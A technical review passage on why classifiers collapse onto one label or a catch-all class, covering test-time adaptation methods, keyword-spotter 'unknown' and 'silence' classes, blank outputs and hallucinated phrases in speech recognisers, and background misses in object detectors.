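In a trained network, the features of each class form a cluster, and the decision boundaries run between the clusters. Nielen and colleagues argue that corruption or a new hospital's equipment moves some clusters partly across a boundary, where they merge with another class's cluster. The network then predicts that class too often. For instance, fog may give photographs some of the visual features of geysers, though the study did not test this explanation.

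*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured such movement on ImageNet-C by comparing the features of misclassified photographs with the final layer's weights for each label. The features lay far from the weights of the correct label and closer to those of the predicted one, and this gap widened as noise or snow became stronger. Some gap is expected because a network predicts the label whose weights best match the features. The widening is more informative, but it doesn't show whether photographs from many classes moved towards the same wrong label.

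Entropy minimisation tightens whatever clusters it finds. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes the method as refining clusters, and says it fails when they drift away from their original class centres during long adaptation. Nielen and colleagues add that the failure can begin before the first update. If most tumour images already lie on the "normal" side of the boundary, the method treats them and the normal images as one cluster. Tightening that cluster pulls in more of the remaining tumour images, so the next update starts from a larger skew.

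Inputs influence each other because they all pass through the same γ and β. A simplified example shows how a majority can grow. Suppose three tissue images have log-odds of +1, +1 and −1 in favour of "normal", and adaptation can only shift all three by the same amount. For log-odds s and a probability p of "normal", the push that lowers entropy is

s · p(1 − p).

This gives +0.197 for each of the first two images and −0.197 for the third. The sum is positive, so all three move towards "normal". Once the shift exceeds 1, the third image is also labelled "normal", and from then on all three increase the shift.

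If adaptation could instead only multiply the log-odds by a common factor, all three images would keep their labels and their predictions would become more confident. Real networks can do both, in many layers and for many features, so the majority label does not always spread to the other images. When most tumour images are on the correct side of the boundary, tightening their cluster can also move the rest back to that side. This would explain why the skew at hospital 4 shrank.

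### A bound on the top label's share

Kang and Guo's Proposition 2 relates the entropy loss to the probability of a single label. Let L be the average entropy of a batch, measured in nats. If every input in the batch already ranks the same label k* first, then the average probability of k* is at least

exp(−L).

To see why, take a single input whose largest probability is m. For every label, −log pₖ is at least −log m. The entropy H is an average of these terms, so it is also at least −log m, and m is therefore at least exp(−H). Over the batch, the average of m is then at least the average of exp(−H), which is at least exp(−L).

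With ten labels, the loss is at most 2.30, where the bound is 0.10. The bound rises to 0.61 at a loss of 0.5 and to 0.90 at a loss of 0.1. As the method reduces the loss towards zero, the probability of k* must approach 1.

The proposition applies only if the network ranks k* first for every input, which means its predicted labels have already collapsed to k*. It shows that the collapsed network becomes more confident in k*, but does not explain how "geyser" could rise from 25.5% to 99.3% of predictions.

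Kang and Guo argue that feature compression can make one label rank first for every image, and that this persists because the leading logit always gets the largest push. But CLIP's features under real corruption are not compressed enough to guarantee this. The argument about persistence also assumes that each input's logits can move independently, whereas in practice they move together through the shared parameters γ and β. Those shared parameters better explain how a partial majority grows, as in the example with three images.

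### Collapse in vision-language models

Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven models that compare images with texts, using CIFAR-10 images with each of the 15 standard corruptions at full strength. They reset the model before each corruption and counted a run as a collapse if one label received more than half of the predictions. Each label was correct for 10% of the images. The last two columns of the table are averages over the corruptions on which the model collapsed.

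| Model | Corruptions with collapse | Share of the top label | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 15 of 15 | 95.8% | 35.1% → 12.1% |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 15 of 15 | 94.6% | 42.5% → 13.0% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 11 of 15 | 72.8% | 58.8% → 31.4% |
| SigLIP | 6 of 15 | 76.9% | 40.6% → 26.4% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 4 of 15 | 80.1% | 43.7% → 23.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | 1 of 15 | 60.7% | 73.8% → 44.2% |
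| MetaCLIP | 0 of 15 | – | – |

Six of the seven models collapsed on at least one corruption, some far more often than others. For the CLIP vision transformer, Tent raised average accuracy under weather effects from 76.5% to 84.8% but lowered it under noise from 44.7% to 24.0%. Tent made this model's already similar features even more alike on the corruptions where the model collapsed, and spread them out on the others.

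Two ordinary classifiers fared better on the same corruptions. Their top label received 20% of predictions after Tent on average, and their accuracy rose.

A collapsed network is unlikely to recover by itself. When one label has a probability of 1, the gradient on every logit is zero, so later batches barely change the network. Niu and colleagues recorded gradients that grew sharply as the network began to collapse, then fell to almost zero. When Kang and Guo ran the CLIP vision transformer through all 15 corruptions without resetting it, accuracy with Tent dropped to 10.4% on ten labels and 1.5% on 100 labels, close to guessing.

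### Discarding unreliable inputs

Niu and colleagues interpreted the surge in gradients as a cause of collapse. Their method, SAR, ignores inputs whose entropy is above a threshold, which removes many inputs with large gradients. It also favours parameter values where small changes have little effect on the entropy. If the average entropy falls too low, SAR restores the original parameters.

Nielen and colleagues conclude that large gradients are a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. They measured each image's gradient before adaptation, grouped the images by gradient size and adapted the network on one group at a time. Groups with large gradients did no worse than groups with small ones, both where adaptation worked and where it collapsed. But the surge in gradients comes later, during adaptation, so their test doesn't rule out that it speeds up a collapse already under way.

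They also suggest that the filter helps by opening a gap along the decision boundary, which can help merged clusters separate. Entropy is highest near the boundary, so the filter leaves out inputs there, many of which are on the wrong side after clusters have merged. Experiments in *The Entropy Enigma* suggest that the entropy of individual images matters less to the method's success than researchers had assumed, which is a reason for caution about filters in general.

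A filter cannot remove inputs that the model classifies confidently but wrongly, and the model can still reach zero entropy on the remaining inputs by giving them all the same label. With ConvNeXt-CLIP, SAR's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs was 11.9%, compared with 41.5% for Tent and 64.2% without adaptation. On ImageNet-C, SAR restored the model's original parameters 11 times, but accuracy still fell from 27.2% to 1.6%.

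ZeroSiam changes the network instead of the selection of inputs. It adds a small layer before the final one, minimises the entropy of the output that passes through this layer, and penalises differences between that output and the one that bypasses the layer. Chen, Niu and colleagues report that this slows the growth of a dominant label. But the objective still permits a constant answer, because the entropy and the penalty are both zero when both outputs give the same label with certainty. The protection must therefore come from how the parameters change during adaptation.

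### Reweighting by predicted label

Nielen and colleagues propose a method called DSBR, which keeps every input but gives less weight to those with a common predicted label. The weight of an input with predicted label k is

1 / (K · Pₖ),

where K is the number of labels and Pₖ is a running estimate of how often the network predicts k. If 85% of predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumour", the weights are 0.59 and 3.33. Each label then contributes half of the total weight, so the majority can no longer outvote the minority.

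DSBR gradually removed the skew on the foggy photographs that had made Tent collapse. On the tissue images from five hospitals, the ResNet-50's average accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. With DSBR, it did not collapse on any pair of hospitals.

The method treats an uneven set of predictions as a mistake. Nielen and colleagues also tested streams where one class dominated each batch, so uneven predictions within a batch were correct. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C with corruptions at full strength. The decay, 0.9 by default, sets how slowly the running estimate changes.

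| Method | ResNet-50, mixed batches | ResNet-50, one class at a time | Vision transformer, mixed batches | Vision transformer, one class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| SAR | 36.7% | 37.8% | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% | 64.6% | 86.4% |
| DSBR, decay 0.9 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| DSBR, decay 0.99 | 49.7% | 46.8% | 64.9% | 56.2% |

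With the default setting, the vision transformer did worse with DSBR than with Tent when classes arrived one at a time. If the images in a batch really are geysers, the formula gives less weight to the correct predictions and more to the few mistakes. A slower running estimate helps because it averages over more classes.

ROID, an earlier method, favours varied predictions and also adjusts them for an estimated label mix. It had both the best and the worst result on these streams, probably because the estimate helps when the network is accurate enough to recognise which class is arriving and hurts when it is not.

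### Rewarding variety and aligning with a reference

Another long-standing alternative, listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), is to maximise mutual information. For a batch, this is

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The first term keeps the average prediction spread over many labels, and the second makes each prediction confident, as in Tent. With two images and two labels, I is 1 bit if the network puts all its probability on a different label for each image, and 0 if it puts all its probability on the same label for both.

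But I is also 0 if both images have the same probabilities, 60% for one label and 40% for the other. It stays 0 if both predictions move to complete certainty about one label, so the objective does not penalize that move. Kang and Guo prove that I approaches zero as features become more compressed, which is when a batch most needs protection from collapse.

Their own method, CAMA, therefore compares the average prediction p̄ with a reference distribution π. Its loss is

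average entropy + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the comparison. With an even reference and λ = 2, the two identical predictions of 60% and 40% have a loss of 0.97 + 2 × 0.03 = 1.03 bits. Certainty about one label has a loss of 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 bits, and an even split has a loss of 1 bit. Collapse is now the worst of the three. Kang and Guo prove that for identical predictions and any λ above 1, the lowest loss always leaves some probability on every label.

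On the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, CAMA raised the accuracy of the CLIP vision transformer from 61.2% to 79.5%. With CAMA, the most frequently predicted label's share of predictions stayed within 5.4 percentage points of its true 10% share for all seven models on every corruption.

The comparison with a reference may matter less than the theory suggests. When λ = 1 and the reference is even, CAMA's loss equals −I plus a constant, where I is the mutual information. For noise on ImageNet-C, CAMA used λ between 1.00 and 1.01, so it was almost purely maximising I, and the model did not collapse. The features were evidently still varied enough for this to work. On the smaller sets of labels, λ was well above 1, and fixed values below 1 lowered accuracy by up to 54 points.

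CAMA estimates its reference from the first few batches, using only how the network ranks the labels for each image. It then evens out the result so that the most common label is at most about 1.17 times as common as the rarest. This keeps the corruption's skew out of the reference, but it also keeps out any large real skew. Kang and Guo report that the reference works almost as well as the true label frequencies. But their test sets are balanced, so a nearly even reference was bound to be close to the true frequencies.

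### When the label mix really is skewed

CAMA also performs poorly when the mix of classes changes over time. On CIFAR-10 streams where images of the same class tended to arrive together, its accuracy was 60.8% when the grouping was mild and 56.0% when it was strong, both below the unadapted model's 61.2%. Storing 600 earlier images and mixing some of them into each batch raised these figures to 74.6% and 67.2%. The stored images help because the classes are balanced over the long run. If one class made up most of the stream, it would also make up most of the stored images.

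*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that a correction for class frequencies can make predictions worse when it assumes the wrong frequencies for the test data. It compares two corrections on a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five of the ten classes had lost 90% of their images. One divided the network's probabilities by these uneven training frequencies, and the other treated all classes as equally common. The first did better on a roughly balanced test stream because it removed a bias towards the common classes. It did worse when the test stream was as uneven as the training data, because it suppressed a preference that was now correct.

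*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) builds harder, more skewed ImageNet-C streams, in which common classes appear 25 to 250 times as often as rare ones. In its strictest version, only 50 of the 1,000 classes appear, so a method that tries to spread its predictions evenly across all classes has the wrong target throughout. Using several adapted versions of a network helps only a little on uneven streams. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), a plain ensemble gained only 0.47 points over a single-network method on a vision transformer.

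The predicted labels alone don't show which assumption is right. If 85% of predictions at a new hospital are "normal", the network may be missing most of the tumours, as it was at hospital 5, or 85% of the tissue may really be normal. DSBR would use the same weights in both cases. A small labelled sample from that hospital, or a reliable estimate of how common tumours are in its images, would help distinguish the two cases.

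## Unknown, silence and blank outputs in speech models

A keyword spotter is a small program that detects a few fixed words. Most of the sound that reaches it belongs in a catch-all class. Without one, the spotter would have to label a slammed door "stop", "go" or some other command.

In *Normalise or condition?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a spotter for spoken commands to a drone. It makes a new decision every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. Even if only one decision in a thousand wrongly triggered a command, the drone would receive 36 false commands an hour.

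### Garbage models

Speech engineers used catch-all classes long before neural networks took over the task. López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, date the "keyword/filler" approach to around 1990. It uses one hidden Markov model for the keyword and another, the filler, for everything else. The spotter reports the keyword when

P(audio | keyword model) / P(audio | filler model) > θ,

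where θ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Engineers also call the filler a garbage model or background model. The "Alexa" spotter in *Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference* (2018) had a filler with one state for other speech and one for sound without speech, much like today's "unknown" and "silence" labels.

A good filler matches any speech fairly well, but matches the keyword worse than the keyword's own model does. *Streaming Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting using Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) enforced this by removing every path through the filler that contained the keyword's sounds. *Sequence Discriminative Training for Deep Learning based Acoustic Keyword Spotting* (2018) gave the filler an adjustable weight, which controls the balance between missed keywords and false alarms.

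The first neural keyword spotter to work without hidden Markov models appeared in 2014. Such networks directly output a probability for each keyword and each catch-all label. They learn the catch-all labels from examples, just as they learn the keywords, so what they assign to those labels depends on which examples the developer chooses.

### How Speech Commands builds its catch-all classes

The Speech Commands collection contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words. The 25 words that are not commands in the standard task include the digits, "bed", "happy" and "Marvin". Warden picked some, such as "tree", because they sound like target words, and others because they cover many speech sounds.

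The code that assembles the training data, TensorFlow's *input data* (2017), belongs to Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. It builds the two catch-all classes in different ways:

- For "unknown", it shuffles the recordings of all 25 other words and keeps a small number of them.
- For "silence", it mutes a recording completely and adds one second of background noise at a random volume between 0 and 1. The noise comes from a few long files, which include running water, machinery and computer-generated noise.

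By default, the training script from TensorFlow (2017) adds 10 "unknown" and 10 "silence" examples for every 100 command recordings. Each of these two classes makes up 10/120, or 8.3%, of the examples, about the same share as each command.

The sample for "unknown" includes few recordings of each word. The ten commands have 38,546 recordings in total, so "unknown" gets about 3,850 of the 67,283 recordings of other words, or roughly 150 per word, compared with about 3,850 per command. The code selects these recordings once, before training starts. Lin and colleagues instead drew a new selection for each pass through the data, which gives the network more varied examples.

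Another version of the dataset, packaged by TensorFlow, has far more "unknown" examples than examples of any single command. A network trained on this version would favour "unknown" if it fell back on its optimal constant solution. Class frequency would not cause this preference in a network trained with the default script.

The script also adds noise to 80% of the word recordings, but at a volume of at most 0.1. The average noise volume is 0.05 in those recordings and 0.5 in the "silence" examples. Loud noise is therefore strong evidence for "silence" during training, which may explain why the speech network discussed earlier labelled a million random waveforms "silence".

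### Why "unknown" can border on every command

A network can recognise "stop" from the features of one word, but it has to apply the label "unknown" to 25 words with little in common, and ideally to every other word in the language. A simple way to do this is to give "unknown" a moderate score for almost any speech, so that a command gets the highest score only if its own features are strong.

Suppose a clear recording of "stop" scores 9 for "stop" and 5 for "unknown". If a bad microphone cuts off the first consonant, the score for "stop" drops to 4 while the score for "unknown" stays at 5, so the network predicts "unknown". This prediction is reasonable, since the remaining sound, "top", is not a command.

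If most commands are misclassified as "unknown" in this way, the "unknown" region borders most of the commands' regions. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Under universal perturbations, "left" was the most common wrong label more often than "unknown", so inputs from many classes can be misclassified as a label that isn't a catch-all.

The opposite error also occurs. In most versions of the drone spotter, between 4 and 6 of every 100 non-command words triggered a command. Non-command words are so varied that they are hard to separate from commands.

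### Noise alone and speech in noise

The training examples suggest that different kinds of errors end up in the two catch-all classes. Noise without speech resembles the "silence" examples, while muffled or clipped speech is more likely to resemble the "unknown" examples, which are spoken words. A model could assign a command under very loud noise to either class.

Lin and colleagues tested the first of these cases. Their spotter had ten commands plus "unknown" and "silence", and they trained versions of it with different kinds of noise. They then tested every version on drone rotor noise that was not in any version's training data. The table gives accuracy at several signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power, and at −15 dB the noise has about 32 times the power of the speech.

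| Noise in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at 0 dB | Accuracy at −15 dB | Noise-only clips not labelled "silence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 61.2% | 15.8% | 100.0% |
| Speech Commands noise files | 96.0% | 82.6% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| Rotors of another drone | 96.7% | 89.6% | 42.8% | 3.6% |

The network reliably labelled rotor noise as "silence" only after it had trained on similar noise. The network that trained without noise never predicted "silence". Lin and colleagues call the last column a false-alarm rate, but their definition also counts clips labelled "unknown", which would not move the drone.

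These results also show a weakness of the standard Speech Commands test. Its "silence" clips come from the same noise files that the training code uses, so a high score on them does not show that a keyword spotter will ignore new kinds of noise.

Loudness helps a network tell noise from a faint word, and some noise-removal methods discard loudness information. One method in the drone study estimated the steady background level from the previous two seconds and subtracted it. Average accuracy on noisy clips rose from 81.2% to 83.2%, but false commands rose from 0.8 to 7.7 an hour over 4.4 hours of rotor noise. With the threshold set to allow one false command an hour, the spotter detected 75.3% of commands at 0 dB, compared with 84.2% without the subtraction. Giving the network the background level as a second input worked better and produced about one false command an hour at the original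 threshold.

Rotor noise alone was also an easy test. The plain spotter triggered 27 times an hour when a loudspeaker near the drone played sounds such as alarms and footsteps, and 143 times an hour when it played speech, although some of that speech contained real command words. Training with everyday sounds and overlapping words reduced these rates to 15 and 66. But the same training raised the number of triggers per 100 non-command words from 3.8 to 6.2.

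### Where missed commands go

The drone study does not report which wrong labels the noisy commands received. Tests on continuous sound provide evidence on whether the spotter carries out a wrong command or does nothing.

In 2018, Warden played ten minutes of words and noise to an early keyword spotter. It identified 46% of the words correctly, gave 3% a wrong label and missed 51%, so nearly all of its failures were missed words. It never reported a word where nobody had spoken. On separate, neatly cut recordings, it was right 88.2% of the time.

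A spotter can miss a word even when "unknown" and "silence" are not the most likely labels, because most spotters also require a minimum probability. The drone spotter averages its probabilities over three decisions and acts only if a command stays above 0.7 for two decisions in a row. If "stop" gets 0.6 and "unknown" gets 0.2, the drone does nothing, although "stop" is the most likely label. The threshold works as a second catch-all, and error counts for continuous sound combine its misses with those from "unknown" and "silence".

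*Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) set its keyword spotter's thresholds to allow one false alarm every ten hours. With a single microphone, the spotter missed 26.7% of keywords at −10 dB, 71.2% at −15 dB and all of them at −25 dB. At −25 dB it gave no response to any recording, which is equivalent to a classifier's total collapse onto one label. A strict limit on false alarms makes this collapse more likely.

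### The blank symbol

Recognisers that transcribe whole sentences can have a catch-all label at every time step. Two common designs, CTC (connectionist temporal classification) and the transducer, divide the audio into short steps and add a "blank" to the list of output symbols. A blank adds nothing to the transcript. CTC produces one symbol per step, merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, so "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". If the model outputs a blank where a letter or word belongs, that letter or word is missing from the transcript, which is called a deletion error.

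Blanks are common by design. *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a transducer represents T steps of audio and U pieces of text as a sequence of T + U symbols. With 100 steps and 12 pieces of text, 100 of the 112 symbols (89%) are blanks. A network that ignored the audio and relied only on these frequencies would always predict a blank.

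A blank can also win at every step when an empty transcript is unlikely overall. Suppose a CTC recogniser processes three steps, and at each one gives 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to the letter "a". Choosing the most likely symbol each time produces an empty transcript, which has a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Six different sequences produce the transcript "a". Three contain one "a", two contain two neighbouring ones, and one contains three. Their total probability is

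3 × 0.144 + 2 × 0.096 + 0.064 = 0.688.

The decoder outputs the empty transcript even though "a" is three times as likely. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial transcripts and comparing their overall probabilities.

Chiu and colleagues found that beam search can fail too. They trained a transducer on YouTube clips of up to about 15 seconds and tested it on videos of up to 30 minutes. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) was 22.3% on the longer videos, mainly because of deletions, which increased as training continued.

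They cut one video that had many deletions to different lengths. Early in training, the probability of a blank at the start hardly depended on the length. Later it varied widely, especially for cuts longer than 15 seconds, although the opening steps never contained speech. In another example, the empty transcript stayed among the candidates, overtook the correct ones and finally pushed them out. Short, common phrases then replaced the correct candidates. One included "subscribe", which nobody said in the video but which was probably frequent in the training data.

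Hiding parts of the training audio, adding noise to the network's weights and varying its starting state reduced the error rate on the long videos to 14.8%. Similar changes cut the error rate on YouTube videos from 67.0% to 25.3% for a transducer trained on short search queries. A third model, trained only on audiobooks, had an error rate of 99.8% on YouTube. A recogniser that wrote nothing would have an error rate of exactly 100%, so this one may have written very little. Splitting the videos into overlapping segments lowered the rate to 33.0%.

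These are older models, and the main change tested was in the length and type of recording. *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (2019) had already found both weaknesses in transducers. The results show that unfamiliar audio can make the models predict blanks too often, but they don't show how often added noise has the same effect.

### Attacks that silence a recogniser

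Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, has no blank symbol. It writes a transcript piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends the text. If the marker comes first, the transcript is empty.

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make Whisper return an empty transcript for almost any recording by adding one sound, about two thirds of a second long, to the start. This worked on 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings across eight versions of Whisper. Random sound of the same length had no such effect. Most of the recordings that still produced text were long.

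This attack aimed to produce an empty transcript, so its success doesn't show that Whisper tends towards silence by itself. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built a universal perturbation with no target transcript for DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. They counted the characters that the attack deleted, inserted or changed and divided by the length of the original transcript. Deleting everything gives exactly 1. The average reached 1.11, so blanks alone cannot explain the result, and the attack made DeepSpeech add text in at least some transcripts.

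### Stock phrases from audio without speech

Whisper often writes text when nobody has spoken. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested the large-v3 version on 301,317 recordings without speech, including traffic, animals, artificial noise and complete silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the recordings.

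The most common outputs were "thank you" (24.8% of these transcripts) and "thanks for watching" (10.3%). The ten most common made up just over half of the transcripts, while about a third of the transcripts appeared only once. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) likewise describes the invented text as systematic rather than random, with many acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles.

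The sound has only a limited influence on which phrase Whisper invents. When Barański and colleagues changed the length of 200 recordings, usually less than a third of the invented transcripts matched Whisper's transcripts of the originals. Whisper invented text for 11.6% of ten-second recordings and 62.3% of thirty-second ones, and 84.6% of the text for the longer recordings came from its 30 most common phrases.

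Barański and colleagues trace many of the phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Captions often contain thanks or subtitle credits, some of which probably appear over music or silence. Whisper may have learned these phrases as the usual text for music or silence, much as language models learned typical answers for unfamiliar questions. The word "subscribe" in the transducer's output probably has a similar origin.

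Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured higher rates using different recordings and settings. The same version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of recordings of quiet room noise, 97.0% of music recordings and 89.9% of recordings of other sounds. If punctuation counts as output, the rate was 100% in all three groups.

### Teaching a recogniser to stay silent

Developers can train a recogniser on audio that contains no speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on such audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds. But the training had made all text less likely, including correct text. The model recognised only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an original Whisper model, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of recordings with repeated speech.

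To fix this, Zolkepli added training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the stock phrases, so that the network has to learn when "thank you for watching" is correct. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of otherwise identical models, using these recordings for only one model in each pair. The model trained with them output words nobody had said less often in 31 pairs and recognised more spoken phrases in 32. The best model recognised 82.7% of spoken phrases and wrote words for only 2.4% of the room-noise recordings, but it did so for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

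Another solution is to run a separate silence detector before the recogniser. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after spoken sentences, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8%. A good speech detector removed most of the added sound and lowered the rate to 8.0%. When they instead deleted repetitions and a list of known stock phrases from the transcript, the rate fell to 17.1%. The list omits "thank you", the most common phrase Whisper invents, because people say it too often for a program to delete it safely.

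### When doing nothing is the wrong answer

A voice-controlled light switch can usually return "unknown" safely, because the user can repeat the command. The same output from a device that listens for calls for help can leave somebody without assistance, so the two devices should use different probability thresholds for acting.

Let p be the probability that somebody gave the command, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

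p > F / (F + M).

If switching off a light by mistake is three times as bad as missing a command, the switch should act only when p, the probability that the command was spoken, is above 0.75. If missing a call for help is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the emergency device should act whenever p is above 0.01. It should therefore respond when the model assigns 0.60 to "unknown" and 0.25 to "help", even though "unknown" is the most likely label.

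Such a low threshold can cause too many false alarms. Even one every ten hours adds up to 876 a year. If a person really calls for help twice a year, more than 99% of the alarms are false, and the people who receive them may stop responding. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) describes a training method intended to reduce false alarms. A device could also respond in stages, for example by asking whether the person needs help before it calls anyone.

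The safe answer can differ between commands on the same device. The drone spotter accepts "stop" at all times, while "on" and "off" control whether the drone responds to movement commands. A false "stop" interrupts the work, but missing a real one could cause an accident.

Keeping "unknown" and "silence" separate helps with these choices, because a device can ask the speaker to repeat the word after "unknown" but has no reason to ask after "silence". The most dangerous case is then a cry for help that the device labels "silence" because of loud noise. The device may give "help" a probability so close to zero that lowering the threshold would not be enough, but cleaner audio can improve detection. In the 2025 tests with several microphones, noise cancellation reduced the share of missed keywords at −15 dB from 71.2% to 2.8%, with the same limit on false alarms.

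Developers can also monitor how often a device gives each answer, since a sudden rise in "unknown" may reveal a fault or an attack. But Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) showed in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* that an attacker can choose which wrong labels a spoken-command model outputs so that their overall frequencies look normal.

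## Background and "normal" classes in vision models

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. To find them, it classifies many candidate regions, most of which contain no target. Those regions belong to the class "background", which covers everything the developers did not list as a target. If the targets are "person" and "dog", trees, fences and frisbees are all background. When the detector classifies a region containing a dog as background, it draws no box there and misses the dog.

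### How a detector scores candidate regions

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, studied two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN from 2015 and RetinaNet from 2017. Both go through four steps:

1. Propose candidate regions. For a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet uses a fixed grid of 163,206 overlapping boxes. Faster R-CNN also starts from a dense grid, but a small network first estimates how likely each box is to contain any object at all, and only the best 1,000 go on to the next step.
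2. Score the labels for each region, and adjust the region's edges to fit the object better.
3. Drop every region in which no target label reaches a minimum score, which was 0.3 in this study.
4. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest score.

COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 target labels, has about seven target objects per picture. Even if 20 of RetinaNet's boxes fitted each object, more than 99.9% of the boxes would be background.

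The minimum score in step 3 works as a second catch-all, like the probability threshold in a keyword spotter. If the highest-scoring target label for a region is "dog" with a score of 0.28, the detector drops the region, and Miller and colleagues count this as classifying the dog as background.

### How training handles the imbalance

A network that doesn't use its input does best by predicting the label frequencies in its training data, and for a detector almost all of those labels are background. Developers use several methods to stop background from dominating training, and each changes this default prediction.

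Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN sample the regions they train on. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains that the first stage filters out most of the background, and the second can then train on one object region for every three background regions. Another option is to train mainly on the regions that the detector currently gets most wrong. With the one-to-three ratio, the best constant prediction gives background a probability of 75% and each of the 80 COCO labels about 0.3% on average, so background is still the default prediction.

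*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which introduced RetinaNet, keeps all the regions and changes the loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the usual loss is −log p. The focal loss is

−(1 − p)ᵞ log p,

where the extra factor is close to zero for regions that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Suppose γ is 2, and a picture has 100,000 easy background regions with p = 0.99 and 100 difficult object regions with p = 0.1. Under the usual loss, the background regions contribute about 1,005 in total and the object regions 230. Under the focal loss, the contributions are about 0.1 and 187, so the object regions now determine almost everything the network learns from this picture.

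The focal loss also changes the detector's fallback prediction. Suppose a detector has a single target label and one region in a thousand contains an object. The best constant probability of "object" is 0.1% under the usual loss and about 7% under the focal loss with γ = 2, so background is still the more probable label, but by a smaller margin.

Instead of a grid, DETR, the detector from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), has a fixed number of output slots, called queries, each of which produces one box and one label. As *MDETR* (2021) describes, an algorithm pairs each real object with one query during training, and the network learns to predict "no object" for the rest. Because most queries are unpaired, DETR gives the "no object" term only a tenth of its normal weight. With 100 queries and seven objects, "no object" is correct for 93% of queries, but the best constant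 prediction gives it a probability of only 9.3 / (9.3 + 7), or 57%. The other 43% is split among the target labels, so "no object" is still the most likely label.

These calculations describe a detector that ignores the image, but they suggest that a real detector is likely to predict background when a region's features are too weak to favour any target.

### Why detectors miss objects

Miller and colleagues looked inside the two detectors to find the step at which each missed object was lost. They called a box well placed if the area it shares with the object is at least half of the total area that the two cover. For each missed object, they then went through the possible causes in order:

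1. If a well-placed box scored at least 0.3 for the correct label, step 4 must have removed it in favour of a badly placed box with a higher score.
2. Otherwise, if a well-placed box scored at least 0.3 for another target, the detector confused two targets.
3. If there were well-placed boxes but none scored 0.3 for any target, the detector classified the object as background.
4. If no final box was well placed but a candidate region had been, the adjustment in step 2 moved it off the object.
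5. If no candidate region was well placed either, the proposal step failed.

Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The table divides these misses by cause.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| No well-placed candidate region | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Confused with another target | 12.2% | 9.5% |
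| Correct box removed as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Box moved off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Faster R-CNN therefore misclassified about 17% of all COCO objects as background, and RetinaNet 25%, several times as many as all the wrong target labels combined. If anything, the order of the checks understates background's share, because a miss counts as a confusion between targets when one well-placed box gets a wrong target label, even if fifty others get none.

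The detectors differ less than the table suggests, because Faster R-CNN's first network can discard a region that it scores as unlikely to contain an object. This also amounts to classifying the region as background, but the table counts it as a missing candidate. Together, the first two causes account for 78% of misses with Faster R-CNN and 84% with RetinaNet.

Miller and colleagues found that the classifier's scores explained most of the misses that TIDE, an earlier tool, had attributed to poor box placement. TIDE, which uses only the final boxes, had put about 40% of the misses in that category. When Miller and colleagues tried larger feature networks, the share of misses due to background changed by less than one percentage point on COCO. This suggests that the detectors' design or training is the cause.

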